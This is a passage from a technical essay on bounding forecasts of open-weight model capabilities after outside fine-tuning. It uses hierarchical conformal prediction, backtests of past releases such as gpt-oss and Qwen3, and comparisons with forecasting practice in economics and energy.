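| 200 families, 1 fine-tune each | 200 | 11.9 points |

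The 200 fine-tunes in the top row estimate μ about as precisely as seven independent ones would.

Failures also cluster by family, because a family's derivatives share its offset. With a margin of 11.9 points, about one derivative in 700 exceeds the bound if the family's offset is zero, but about half do if the offset is 12 points (two standard deviations). Good average coverage across families is therefore of little help to a developer that publishes only one release.

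### Counting families instead of fine-tunes

These margins assume normal distributions, and five families are far too few to check that assumption for the offsets. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives methods that don't require normality. They apply to data with several observations per subject, such as repeated measurements of the same patients. Predicting another measurement for a known patient is a different task from predicting one for a new patient. Forecasting for another derivative of Llama 3 is like the first task, and forecasting for a derivative of an unreleased family is like the second.

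A simple method for a new family is to draw one error at random from each of the *k* past families. A forecaster who needs only an upper limit can then use these *k* errors as the calibration errors in split conformal prediction.

If the families are exchangeable, the *k* drawn errors and the error of a random derivative from the new family are exchangeable too. The method is valid for any number of fine-tunes per family. But it discards most of the data, and another random draw could give quite a different bound.

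Dunn and colleagues offer two ways to use more of the data. The first averages the families' distributions, giving each family equal weight, and takes the bound from the average. This gives a finite bound even with five families, but its coverage is guaranteed to approach the target only as the number of families grows without limit. The second repeats the random draw many times and combines the results. It guarantees only 90% coverage for a nominal 95% interval, although its coverage in practice is close to 95%. They recommend averaging for people who can accept an approximation and repeated draws for those who need a guarantee. A developer making a safety claim from a handful of families needs a guarantee.

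Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, found a way to use every error and keep the full guarantee. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, which has two parts. Someone could swap whole families without changing the joint probability of the data, and could also swap the observations within any family. Their method is called hierarchical conformal prediction:

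1. Set some families aside for fitting the forecast, and keep the other *K* for calibration.
2. Calculate the forecast error for every derivative in the calibration families.
3. Give each calibration family a total weight of 1/(*K* + 1) and divide it equally among the family's errors.
4. Put the remaining weight of 1/(*K* + 1) on an infinitely large error, which stands for the new family.
5. Take the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α, and add it to the forecast.

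The table applies this to four calibration families with invented errors.

| Family | Errors (points) | Weight of each error |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5, +9 | 10% |
| B | −3, 0, +2, +4 | 5% |
| C | +5 | 20% |
| D | −4, −2, −1, +1, +3 | 4% |
| New family | Infinite | 20% |

For a 75% bound, the forecaster adds up the errors' weights, starting with the smallest error. The total reaches 70% at +5 and 80% at +9, so the margin is 9 points. If the forecaster had ignored the families and treated the twelve errors as exchangeable, the margin would have been the tenth smallest error, 4 points.

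### Why a 95% bound needs 19 families

The calibration families together have a weight of *K*/(*K* + 1). If this is less than 1 − α, the accumulated weight reaches the target only at the infinite error, and the bound becomes the maximum possible score. A finite bound therefore requires

*K*/(*K* + 1) ≥ 1 − α, or *K* ≥ 1/α − 1.

An 80% bound therefore needs four families, a 90% bound needs nine and a 95% bound needs 19, in addition to any families used for fitting. Two-sided 95% intervals from the random-draw method of Dunn and colleagues need 39 families, because each tail gets only half of the permitted error.

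With exactly 19 families, the margin is the largest error of any derivative in any family, even if there are thousands of derivatives. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* why the method is so conservative with few families. With *K* families, the method has to use the quantile of the observed errors at level (1 − α)(*K* + 1)/*K* to make up for the infinite error. For a 95% bound, this level is 100% with 19 families, 97.4% with 39 and 96.0% with 99.

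The guarantee covers one random derivative of the new family. A developer can bound the best derivative instead by using one error per past release, as in the earlier example with ten errors. A family with releases in four sizes contributes four errors, which share the family's weight. If every family has only one release, the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction. Either way, the developer needs 19 families for a 95% bound.

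### What a few results from the new family add

Hierarchical conformal prediction assumes that the forecaster has no fine-tuning results from the new family. Mallick and colleagues extend it to cases where a few results exist, but too few to support a bound of their own. Suppose there are four:

1. Keep only those past families that have more than four results.
2. Choose one of them at random as a "donor", assume that the new family will eventually have as many results as the donor, and drop the donor from the calibration set.
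3. In the new family and each calibration family, use two results to move the forecast toward that family's own average.
4. Use the remaining results for calibration, including the other two from the new family.

Part of the new family's weight is now assigned to observed errors, so less of it is assigned to infinity. If the donor has *N* results, the share assigned to infinity is (*N* − 4)/(*N* − 2). With ten results per family, this share is 75%, and a finite 95% bound requires 15 families, 14 for calibration and one as the donor. With 40 results per family, the share is 95%, and the total required is back to 19 families.

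The larger benefit comes from estimating the offset. In the two-level example, suppose that the forecaster already knows μ, ω and σ exactly. Two results from the new family reduce the variance of its unknown offset from 36 to

1/(1/36 + 2/16) = 6.5,

and the 95% margin falls from 11.9 points to 1.645 × √(6.5 + 16), or 7.8 points.

This works only if the early results come from the same distribution as the later ones, and a developer's own trial fine-tunes may not. The developer could reduce this problem by running the same trials on older model families and relating the results to what outsiders later achieved.

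Mallick and colleagues also assume that the number of results from a family is unrelated to how good those results are. That is doubtful for open-weight models, because people are more likely to fine-tune a model that responds well. Lee and colleagues' original method allows that number to depend on the family's quality, which is a reason to prefer it when popularity varies a lot between families.

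### Estimating the family effect with a statistical model

A forecaster with fewer than 19 families can still calculate a 95% bound by assuming a shape for the distribution of the offsets. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, do this for several benchmarks at once. They give each model a set of hidden skills,

θ = *f* + β*x*,

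where *f* is the family's offset in each skill and *x* contains the logarithms of the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, plus their product. The effect β is the same for all families. An S-shaped curve converts the skills into an expected score on each benchmark, starting from the score that guessing would achieve. The offsets follow a normal distribution across families, and the actual scores vary around their expected values.

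To predict the score of an untested model, the method draws plausible values for the shared parameters, then draws the family's offset given the scores of its other models, and finally draws a score. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the drawn scores as the prediction interval.

Cai and colleagues fitted four skills to 12 benchmarks and 285 models from 170 families. They count a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct are therefore two families with independent offsets, although Llama 3 Instruct was fine-tuned from Llama 3. This may be reasonable for predicting scores, but 170 is far too high a count of separate families for the 19-family rule.

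Nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the actual scores of the ten withheld models, which included Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. But the training data included smaller versions of the same models, so the method had already learned something about each family's offset. The result is good evidence that the method can predict the scores of a larger member of a known family. For a new family, the offset would have to come from the distribution across families, and the intervals would be wider. The ten models also belong to only six families, counted by developer and generation.

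The offsets differ between skills. The chat versions of the Yi-1.5 models were clearly better at following instructions than their base versions but differed little in the other skills. A forecaster who estimates a new family's offset on one benchmark should be careful about applying it to another benchmark.

### Predicting how a new family responds to training

A developer can also run a set of short, standard fine-tunes on the new model and compare its responses with those of older models. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) briefly trained copies of a model on four synthetic tasks, such as rewriting symbols and aggregating tables. They measured how training on each task changed the model's loss on five kinds of text, and used those changes to predict how the model would respond to brief training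 on mathematics, code, science or reading.

They compared two ways of making the prediction. The direct method fits a linear relationship between the pulse results and the response to the real training. The operator method assumes that the response to real training is a weighted mixture of the responses to the four pulses, and estimates the weights from other families. For the operator method, they prove an error bound that has the form

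error ≤ *m* + ε + *b*·*D* + *s*.

Here *m* comes from noise in measuring the new model's pulses, and ε from training effects that the mixture can't represent. *D* is the distance between the new family's correct weights and the average family's, and *b* is how strongly the model responds to training. The last term, *s*, is the error in estimating the average weights, and it grows when the source families differ from one another.

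A developer can reduce *m* by repeating the pulses. Adding source families reduces *s* only if they add more information than disagreement. *D* matters most for a new family, but the developer can't measure it without running the real training on that family. The formula contains no probabilities, so it can't give a 95% margin until someone provides a probability distribution or a limit for *D*.

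Liu and colleagues tested both methods by fitting them to two of three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2) and predicting the third. Both methods reduced the mean squared error by 39.4% compared with a forecast from the model's current capabilities alone. The remaining error was still very large, with a root-mean-square error about 7.8 times the standard deviation of responses in the two source families. A few outcomes that hardly varied in the source families may account for much of this, but the result shows that the spread within known families can be a very misleading guide to a new one.

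They then fitted the methods to all three families and predicted two more, fixing their predictions before running the real training. The errors below are again in units of the standard deviation in the source families.

| Held-out family | Current capabilities only | Direct method | Operator method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1.34 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.17 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

These are substantial improvements on families outside the fitted data. On GLM, however, the operator method predicted the wrong direction for every clear response to science training. Four repeats of the training gave the same directions, so the errors were not due to one unusual run. Liu and colleagues later compared all five families and rejected the assumption of shared weights for code, science and reading, but their result for mathematics was inconclusive. Allowing the weights to differ between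 families reduced the squared error by 17.3% overall and by 48.0% for science.

The study covers 135 checkpoints, but they come from five families, so the counting argument could support a bound of at most 5/6, or 83%. The real training was also very short, with 32 examples and eight steps of LoRA on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A year of work by outsiders could reveal differences between families that such short runs do not.

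Forecasting beyond known models remains a problem even with measurements from the new model. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a small share of the questions, such as 5%. Their preferred method selects informative questions and combines the answers with a form of regression. When they held out whole model families, this method generally remained the best, but its lead over the closest competitors shrank, which means a random split of the models had exaggerated its advantage.

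The same method tends to predict scores that are too low for the strongest models. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the selected questions for models much stronger than those in the fitted data, because such models might answer all of them correctly. A competing method did better for those models. Predictions whose errors average out over all models could therefore still be consistently too low, which is the unsafe direction, for the releases that matter most.

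### Forecasts beyond the largest fitted model

A new release may come from a known family but use more compute than any model in the data. Holding out families at random does not test forecasts for such a release, because the held-out models may lie well within the compute range of the others.

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) test extrapolation by fitting formulas for the loss to smaller runs and predicting the loss of the roughly 10% of runs with the most compute, or of those with the largest datasets. They note that each fit holds only for one architecture family, one training distribution and one training recipe. A forecaster who applies the curve to a new family therefore needs one margin for extrapolation error and another for the family's offset from the curve.

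The uncertainty estimates come from the bootstrap, which draws 200 random resamples of the training runs and refits the formula to each. Agreement between the refits is a poor guide to accuracy. For small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the widely used Chinchilla formula had a typical error of 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss on the high-compute runs, or a factor of about 1.39 in the loss itself. Across the refits, the middle 95% of these errors ranged only from 0.328 to 0.334.

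The bootstrap measures how much a curve moves when the sample changes, but not whether the formula still holds at higher compute. Like other confidence bands for a fitted curve, a band around the refits is too narrow to serve as a prediction bound. A better formula helps, and Bryant and Liu propose one that had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests. It did worse than an existing formula in the other two, so they recommend measuring the uncertainty of any fit and describe a conformal method for doing so.

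A conformal method needs calibration cases that involve the same kind of extrapolation as the new forecast. In an invented example, five models score 10%, 13%, 18%, 25% and 34%, and each used three times the compute of the one before. A forecaster who predicts each of the middle three scores by averaging its two neighbours overestimates each score by 1 point. These errors suggest that the method is accurate and slightly cautious when interpolating.

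The developer's new model lies two steps beyond the fifth. To test a forecast of that length, the forecaster can fit a straight line to the first three scores and predict the fifth. The prediction is 25.7%, which is 8.3 points too low. A line fitted to the last three scores predicts 49.7% for the new model. If the scores continue to accelerate at the same rate, the model will reach 58%, and the forecast will again be 8.3 points too low. The errors from predicting the middle models would not have revealed this underestimate.

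Calibration cases should therefore test the same kind of extrapolation as the forecast. If a release has nine times the compute of any fitted model, the forecaster should predict each earlier model using only models with at most a ninth of that model's compute, and record the error. If the release also belongs to a new family, each fit should exclude the test model's whole family too. Few past models will meet both conditions, and forecasts that share most of their fitted data will not have independent errors. These errors are still more informative than a larger set from easier forecasts.

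### If developers copy and improve on one another

All the counting methods in this section assume that families are exchangeable, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Developers read each other's papers, adopt each other's architectures and train on the outputs of each other's models. A new family also comes after all the others, and its developer has usually learned from them.

Copying between developers violates exchangeability only when it is uneven. If all developers borrow from one another to the same degree, their families' errors are related, but swapping any two families does not change the joint probability of the errors. If instead 19 families belong to ten lineages, and families in a lineage have nearly the same error, the data support a bound of about 10/11, or 91%, rather than 95%. A forecaster can account for this by treating each lineage as one family, if developers disclose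 enough about their training to identify the lineages.

Improvement is harder to deal with, but it need not invalidate the methods, because they require exchangeable errors rather than exchangeable scores. If the forecast already reflects the improvement through the new models' compute or their scores before release, the errors need not rise. They rise if outsiders improve each generation by more than the forecaster expects. They could fall if developers get better at bringing out a model's capability before release and leave less for outsiders to find.

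A moderate upward shift in the new family's error breaks the guarantee. If the new family is exchangeable with 19 past families, its error exceeds all 19 of theirs with probability 5%. If the errors are independent and normal, and the new one has a mean one standard deviation higher, that probability rises to about 23%.

If exchangeability fails, a 95% bound still has coverage of at least 95% − δ, where δ is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability under the true process and its probability under some exchangeable process. However, 19 families are too few to estimate δ.

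Cai and colleagues describe their families as a "working grouping", not a random sample from all possible families, and their intervals express uncertainty on the assumption that the fitted model is right. A developer can likewise use a family effect without claiming that the new family is a random draw, but the 95% level then depends on that assumption, and the developer should list it among the assumptions of the claim.

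Even if the new family is exchangeable with the past ones, a distribution-free 95% bound requires at least 19 families, and thousands of fine-tunes from five families supply only five family offsets. The developer can state how much worse it thinks the new family might be, as a number of points *d*. If the new error minus *d* is exchangeable with the past errors, adding *d* to the bound keeps the 95% guarantee. In the example with the shifted mean, adding one standard deviation brings the chance of failure back from 23% to 5%. The data cannot prove that *d* is large enough, but anyone who thinks it is too small can recalculate the bound with a larger value.

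## What past open releases show about forecast errors

Setting a margin from past errors requires past forecasts, which are hard to find for open-weight models. The release documents for gpt-oss, Inkling and Muse Glimmer discuss later fine-tuning qualitatively but do not predict derivatives' scores, though another developer may have done so. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) comes closest to a forecast. It concludes that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after "robust fine-tuning" with OpenAI's own training software. In its separate study of the model, OpenAI writes that it did not expect "dramatic shifts in general capabilities" from its extra training.

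Neither statement includes a date or a probability. A derivative that reached High would contradict the expectation behind the release, but nobody could measure the error in points because High is a risk level, not a score.

### Rebuilding the record by backtest

A forecaster can still find out how wrong such forecasts would have been. In a backtest, the forecaster uses only data available at a past date and compares the forecast with what followed. For open-weight releases, this takes five steps:

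1. Write down a rule for which releases to include, such as every open-weight model above a certain pretraining compute that came out between two dates.
2. For each release, list the benchmarks in common use on its release date.
3. Freeze the data on that date, keeping only scores that someone had already published.
4. With one fixed method, forecast the highest score any derivative will have reached after 6, 12 and 24 months.
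5. Find the best derivative at each of those dates and record the signed error (actual minus forecast).

The released model should count as one of the candidates in step 5, because a user can go back to it if every derivative is worse. Step 3 applies to the dates when scores appeared as well as the dates when models did. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested many models from 2024 long after their release, so a forecast dated 2024 could not have used those results.

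Each release gives three errors, one for each period, but these errors are not independent. The best score so far cannot fall, so a large surprise in month five also appears in the 12-month and 24-month outcomes. The forecaster should therefore calculate a separate margin for each period. Recent releases will also lack some outcomes. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, so its 24-month outcome will not exist until August 2027.

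The recorded errors will tend to be too small, because step 5 finds only public derivatives. It misses, for example, a model that a criminal group improves and keeps private.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a similar backtest on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, though they forecast the best models of each period, not the derivatives of one release. They sorted the models by date into four groups of about equal size and tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it on all the earlier groups. The typical error (root mean square) was 8.2 percentage points for the best of six methods and 19.7 for the worst.

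Squaring the errors removes their sign, so a developer cannot tell from these figures how often the forecasts were too low. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer ones.

### What hindsight does to a backtest

The person running a backtest already knows what happened, and this knowledge can influence every choice they make. In 2026, AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, is an obvious benchmark to choose because reasoning models made large gains on it. A forecaster in early 2024 might have picked MMLU, where the best models already scored too close to the top to gain much. For the same releases, a backtest on AIME would show much larger forecast errors than one on MMLU.

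The choice of models has a similar effect. Some releases are well known because outsiders improved them so much, and a record of only those would overstate the errors for an average release. Even a rule that looks neutral can exclude models. Pimpale and colleagues needed ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and only 38 leaderboard models in their data had them.

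Hindsight can also affect the choice of forecasting method. Someone who knows that reinforcement learning later worked well may prefer a curve that rises steeply. A forecaster can guard against this by using the earliest releases to choose the method and scoring it only on later ones. Using an AI model as the forecaster does not help if its training data describe the outcomes.

### Llama and Qwen before and after January 2025

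On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It also released several smaller "distilled" models, made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on solutions R1 generated. These are the best-known case of outsiders adding a new kind of skill to existing weights.

The results of a backtest would depend heavily on exact dates. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and DeepSeek released its distilled version three days before the six-month period ended. If DeepSeek had released it a week later, the six-month error could have been much smaller, and the 12-month error would have been the same.

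The frozen data would also differ between the two families. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, after Llama 3.1 was released and a week before Qwen2.5 was. A forecaster for Llama 3.1 could not have known about o1. Qwen2.5's forecaster would have known that reasoning training worked for one company, but not how well it would transfer to other weights.

The size of the errors that forecasts would have made is less certain. The mathematics boundary for models of a fixed size rose steeply, which suggests a large positive error, but that boundary compares different weights. Calculating a signed error for Llama 3.1 requires a forecast based on data available in July 2024 and the derivative's score on the same test. Explaining the error also requires running the original and the derivative with the same tools and the same limit on reasoning length.

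Let *S*(*m*, *b*) be the score of model *m* with set-up *b*, meaning its tools, prompts and computing time per question. If *r* is the released model, *d* the derivative, *b*₀ the set-up at release and *b*₁ the later one, the total gain is

*S*(*d*, *b*₁) − *S*(*r*, *b*₀) = [ *S*(*d*, *b*₁) − *S*(*r*, *b*₁) ] + [ *S*(*r*, *b*₁) − *S*(*r*, *b*₀) ].

The first bracket is the effect of training, and the second is the effect of the set-up on unchanged weights, which can be large. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b scored 47.9% at low reasoning effort, 52.6% at medium and 62.4% at high, according to OpenAI's model card as quoted by SemiAnalysis. The gain from low to high is 14.5 points, with no additional training. Tools can matter even more. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on the same benchmark from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools, while the best public system known to use that model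 scored 62.2%.

OpenAI attributes most of the gains of its fine-tuned biology model to the browsing tool and to training that stopped the model from refusing, so the first bracket doesn't measure only new skill either. On one test the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the fine-tuned score there is weak evidence of what the model had learned.

Leaked answers can inflate the first bracket too. *AgentMath* (2025) warns that some AIME 2024 and 2025 problems may be in the pretraining data of open models. If so, fine-tuning could raise a score by helping a model recall answers it has seen. As a check, the paper also uses a newer set of 400 olympiad problems whose makers changed the wording and numbers of the originals.

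If a stated bound lets users choose their own tools and reasoning effort, the forecaster should count gains from both as part of the error, along with gains from removing refusals. The forecaster should exclude gains from leaked answers, because the bound assumes that no answers leaked.

### What outsiders have made from gpt-oss and Qwen3

The strongest documented gains among four derivatives from 2026 are in mathematics. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes how two Japanese research institutions further trained both gpt-oss models. They continued pretraining on 400 billion tokens of Japanese, English, mathematics and code, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the smaller model scored 23.3 points higher than its parent, and the larger one 15.0 points higher. However, the larger model scored 8.6 points lower than its parent on GPQA,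 a graduate-level science test, and the developers do not yet know why.

These gains are measured against the parent models at medium reasoning effort, the setting the developers also recommend for their own models. SemiAnalysis lists a score of 97.9% on AIME 2025 for the original gpt-oss-120b with high effort and tools, so no derivative can beat that by more than 2.1 points. The recorded gain would therefore be large if the record fixed medium effort, but almost zero if it allowed any set-up.

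Other measurements also show that raising reasoning effort alone can produce gains of this size. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark where effort mattered most, the original gpt-oss-120b scored 50.0% at low effort, 76.9% at medium and 91.5% at high, a gain of 14.6 points from medium to high.

The Swallow models are still useful evidence about training recipes, because OpenAI had not tried further pretraining. They show that a model can improve at a fixed effort level even after extensive reinforcement learning by its original developer. But the training data were general, and the published results do not include the biology and cybersecurity tests that OpenAI used.

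Two other derivatives had different goals. The *Extending Puzzle* paper cuts gpt-oss-120b down to 88 billion parameters to make it faster. Chroma (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to find documents for another model to read, using over 8,000 synthetic tasks, and reports retrieval as good as that of much larger models. The model runs with software that removes duplicate results and tracks how much more text it can hold, so training and tools both contributed to that result. Neither project tried to make gpt-oss better at biology or hacking, so although such projects add to the number of derivatives, they are not attempts to beat the bound.

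None of these results can confirm or refute OpenAI's estimate. To do that, someone would have to run the best public derivatives on the same professional hacking challenges and biology tests, and OpenAI keeps some of those tests private.

A developer could underestimate a release even after a fine-tuning trial. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports an average gain of 18 points for a derivative of Qwen3-8B on tasks where a model works with software and a command line. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen3-8B brought no benefit, because the model did too poorly with the test software to learn from its attempts. Reinforcement learning worked after a moderate amount of supervised fine-tuning. A developer that had tried only reinforcement learning would have forecast no gain. Some of the 18 points may come from learning to use that particular software, which would not help on a different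 test.

### A forecast that came due in January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also published real forecasts, about a year ahead, of how the best AI models would score on three benchmarks. They fitted a straight line from release date to Chatbot Arena rating, then an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score. The forecasts cover frontier models in general, most of them hosted, but a developer might apply this kind of method to a release.

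They forecast a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified using only their own tests of 17 models with simple tools (the low-elicitation forecast), and 87% after adding the best public results (the high-elicitation forecast). On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. They suggest that the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put less effort into getting high scores. An error record built from tests of dangerous skills may therefore show small past gains only because few people tried to achieve larger ones.

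For the high-elicitation outcome, There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists scores that developers reported for their own models. The highest from before the end of January 2026 is 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5. For low elicitation, the nearest match comes from gu-log's blog post *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), which describes a comparison where every model had only a command line and a simple loop.

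| Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast score | Nearest outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High elicitation | 87% | 80.9% (November 2025) | −6.1 points |
| Low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% (February 2026) | +22.8 points |

The low-elicitation forecast was too low and the high-elicitation forecast was too high. Pimpale and colleagues expected elaborate tools to add 33 points, but the two outcomes are only 4.1 points apart. Developers had probably trained the models to do much of what the tools used to do. The low-elicitation forecast also assumed no extra computing time, but the winning model ran with high reasoning effort, so part of the error comes from longer inference. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

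The low-elicitation case also gives a rough test of margins based on past errors. The forecasting method had a typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the 95% margin is 1.645 × 9.5, or 15.6 points, which would have put the bound at 69.6%. The best score with simple tools was 7.2 points above that bound. The backtest had used other benchmarks and shorter periods, and its errors were smaller than should be expected for a forecast a year ahead across a change in training methods.

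The high-elicitation forecast was better on timing. It predicted a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The directory lists 87.6% for April 2026, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports 97.0% by 1 September.

By then the benchmark had lost much of its credibility, and Vals AI has archived it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82. Some correct solutions would pass anyway, but passing so many makes it likely that the models had partly memorised what the tests check for. The later scores are therefore a poor measure of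 the forecast's error, and the January scores may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Measuring gains in compute

Errors are hard to pool across benchmarks because their points are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for "post-training enhancements". These include fine-tuning a model to use tools, improving prompts, adding software, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data.

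The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If *g*(*C*) is the score at compute *C* without it, and the enhancement raises the score at *C*₀ to *y*, the gain *G* is the number for which

*g*(*G* · *C*₀) = *y*.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but they estimate from published results that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. They also estimate that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a score rises by 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute (an invented figure), an enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase adds 12 × log₁₀ 5 = 8.4 points, and one equivalent to a twentyfold increase adds 15.6.

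A forecaster could use the unit to shift a curve that relates compute to scores. With a gain of 20, a model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations would count as one with 2 × 10²⁵. But Zhang and colleagues already fitted their capability boundary to post-trained models, so the forecaster should count only enhancements that appeared after the fit. The unit also breaks down where the curve is nearly flat, because scoring one point higher can correspond to an enormous increase in compute.

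Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to forecast how these gains grow over time, and a developer setting a release bound needs a very similar forecast. They wrote for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, and explicitly considered open-weight releases, since a released system becomes more capable as people add enhancements. They produced "very rough estimates", warned that the work involved a lot of guesswork, and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

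One problem Lifland and colleagues identify is how enhancements combine. In the invented example, two enhancements with gains of 5 and 4 are worth 15.6 points together if their gains multiply, but 8.4 if the second only repeats what the first achieves. They also recommend measuring dangerous capabilities directly, because an average gain over many tasks may not apply to the one that matters.

### How central banks and energy analysts use past errors

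Other fields have long added error margins to forecasts whose methods don't produce them. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes how the committee that sets US interest rates does this. Since 2007, the committee has published its members' judgments of how uncertain their own forecasts are compared with a benchmark, the root-mean-square error of various private and government forecasters over the past twenty years. Reifschneider and Tulip explain that if most past outcomes fell within a certain band around the forecasts, a forecaster might expect the same of future outcomes.

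A developer could use the errors in forecasts about other developers' releases and state whether it considers its own release more or less predictable than theirs.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues tested whether such margins work in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017). They took 18 quantities, such as gas prices and electricity sales, that a US government agency had forecast for over 30 years. They calculated margins from the early forecasts and scored them against outcomes from 2002 to 2015, using a measure that rewards both good coverage and narrow margins. A normal distribution based on past errors did better than the agency's high and low scenarios for all 18 quantities. The raw list of past errors was the best method in very few cases.

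They also found that past bias was a poor guide to future bias. For most quantities, correcting a forecast by the median past error made it worse. This suggests correcting an upper limit on capability upward more readily than downward. Raising the limit because past forecasts were too low only makes it less tight, but lowering it because they were too high could make the bound fail, and the energy record gives little reason to expect the bias to continue.

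Kaack and colleagues stress that the method requires the distribution of errors to stay the same over time. They consider this doubtful for energy, because forecasting models, technology and regulation change. They also call about 30 past forecasts a very small sample. Open-weight releases have a shorter record, and the technology changes faster.

### A margin from twelve errors

Suppose that a backtest of twelve releases gives these signed errors at 12 months, in percentage points (all invented):

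−6, −4, −3, −2, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 24.

The error of 24 comes from a release for which outsiders made a reasoning-trained derivative that the forecast had not anticipated. If the new release is exchangeable with the twelve, the largest past error supports a bound of 12/13, or about 92%. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 8.0, which gives these options:

| Method | Margin above the forecast | Probability |
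|---|---|---|
| Second-largest error | 9 points | 11/13, or 85% |
| Largest error | 24 points | 12/13, or 92% |
| Normal distribution with the estimated mean | 17.9 points | 95%, if errors are normal |
| Normal distribution centred on zero | 14.6 points | 95%, if errors are normal |

The two margins that assume normally distributed errors have a higher stated probability than the margin set at the largest error, yet both are smaller than that error. One error is so far from the rest that the normal assumption is hard to defend here, although it has worked for energy forecasts. Without that assumption, a developer needs at least 19 releases to claim 95%. These twelve support either a 92% claim with a margin of 24 points or an 85% claim with a margin of 9.

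A forecast error measured in percentage points does not transfer well between tests of different difficulty. If the forecast was 40% and the outcome 64%, adding the same 24 points to a new forecast of 85% gives an impossible 109%. Kaack and colleagues had a similar problem with prices and used logarithms. For benchmark scores, a forecaster can use the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The difference between 40% and 64% is 0.98 in log-odds, and adding 0.98 to the log-odds of 85% gives 93.8%. The forecaster should convert all errors to log-odds before ranking them, because the order may change.

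### Which releases belong in the record

The probability of 92% depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable. Suppose someone adds twelve releases that hardly anyone fine-tuned, all with errors near zero. The largest error is still 24, but there are now 24 releases, so the probability seems to rise to 24/25, or 96%. The added releases don't make the bound any more likely to hold for a new release that will attract many fine-tuners. A developer that expects a popular release should use past releases that were about as popular, judged by what people could have known on the release date.

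A narrower class of past releases is more relevant but has fewer cases. If only five of the twelve models had received reasoning training before release, a developer of such a model could restrict the record to those five. Their largest error would then support a bound at only the 5/6 (83%) level. The developer should choose the criteria for the class before calculating the errors, and publish the excluded releases with their errors so that others can try a different class.

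The same unexpected advances affect releases that came out close together, so their forecast errors are not independent. If four of the twelve releases were less than a year old when a new method arrived in January 2025, that method affected all four 12-month errors. Treating those four as one case leaves nine cases, so the probability that a new release's error stays within the largest past error is only 9/10.

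The hardest decision is how to treat the 2025 jump. In the example, leaving it out reduces the margin from 24 points to 9 but barely changes the probability, from 12/13 to 11/12. A serious argument for leaving it out is that many developers now give their models reasoning training before release, so the release scores already reflect that gain and outsiders cannot add it again.

But the error of 24 also shows how far a method the forecaster did not foresee can move a score. The next such method will differ from the reasoning training of 2025, and developers' adoption of that training is no evidence of when another will arrive.

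Giving the jump less weight looks like a compromise. If the other errors and the new case each have a weight of 1 and the jump has a weight of *w*, a margin of 9 points supports a probability of

11/(12 + *w*).

This is 85% at full weight and 88% at half weight. It reaches 90% only when *w* is below about 0.22, so the 90% margin drops from 24 points to 9 once *w* falls below that value. The twelve errors cannot show whether 0.2 or 0.3 is the right weight.

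The developer can instead treat jumps as a separate regime and state the probability π that one will occur during the period of the claim. If any jump would break the margin of 9 points, the bound fails with probability

π + (1 − π)/12.

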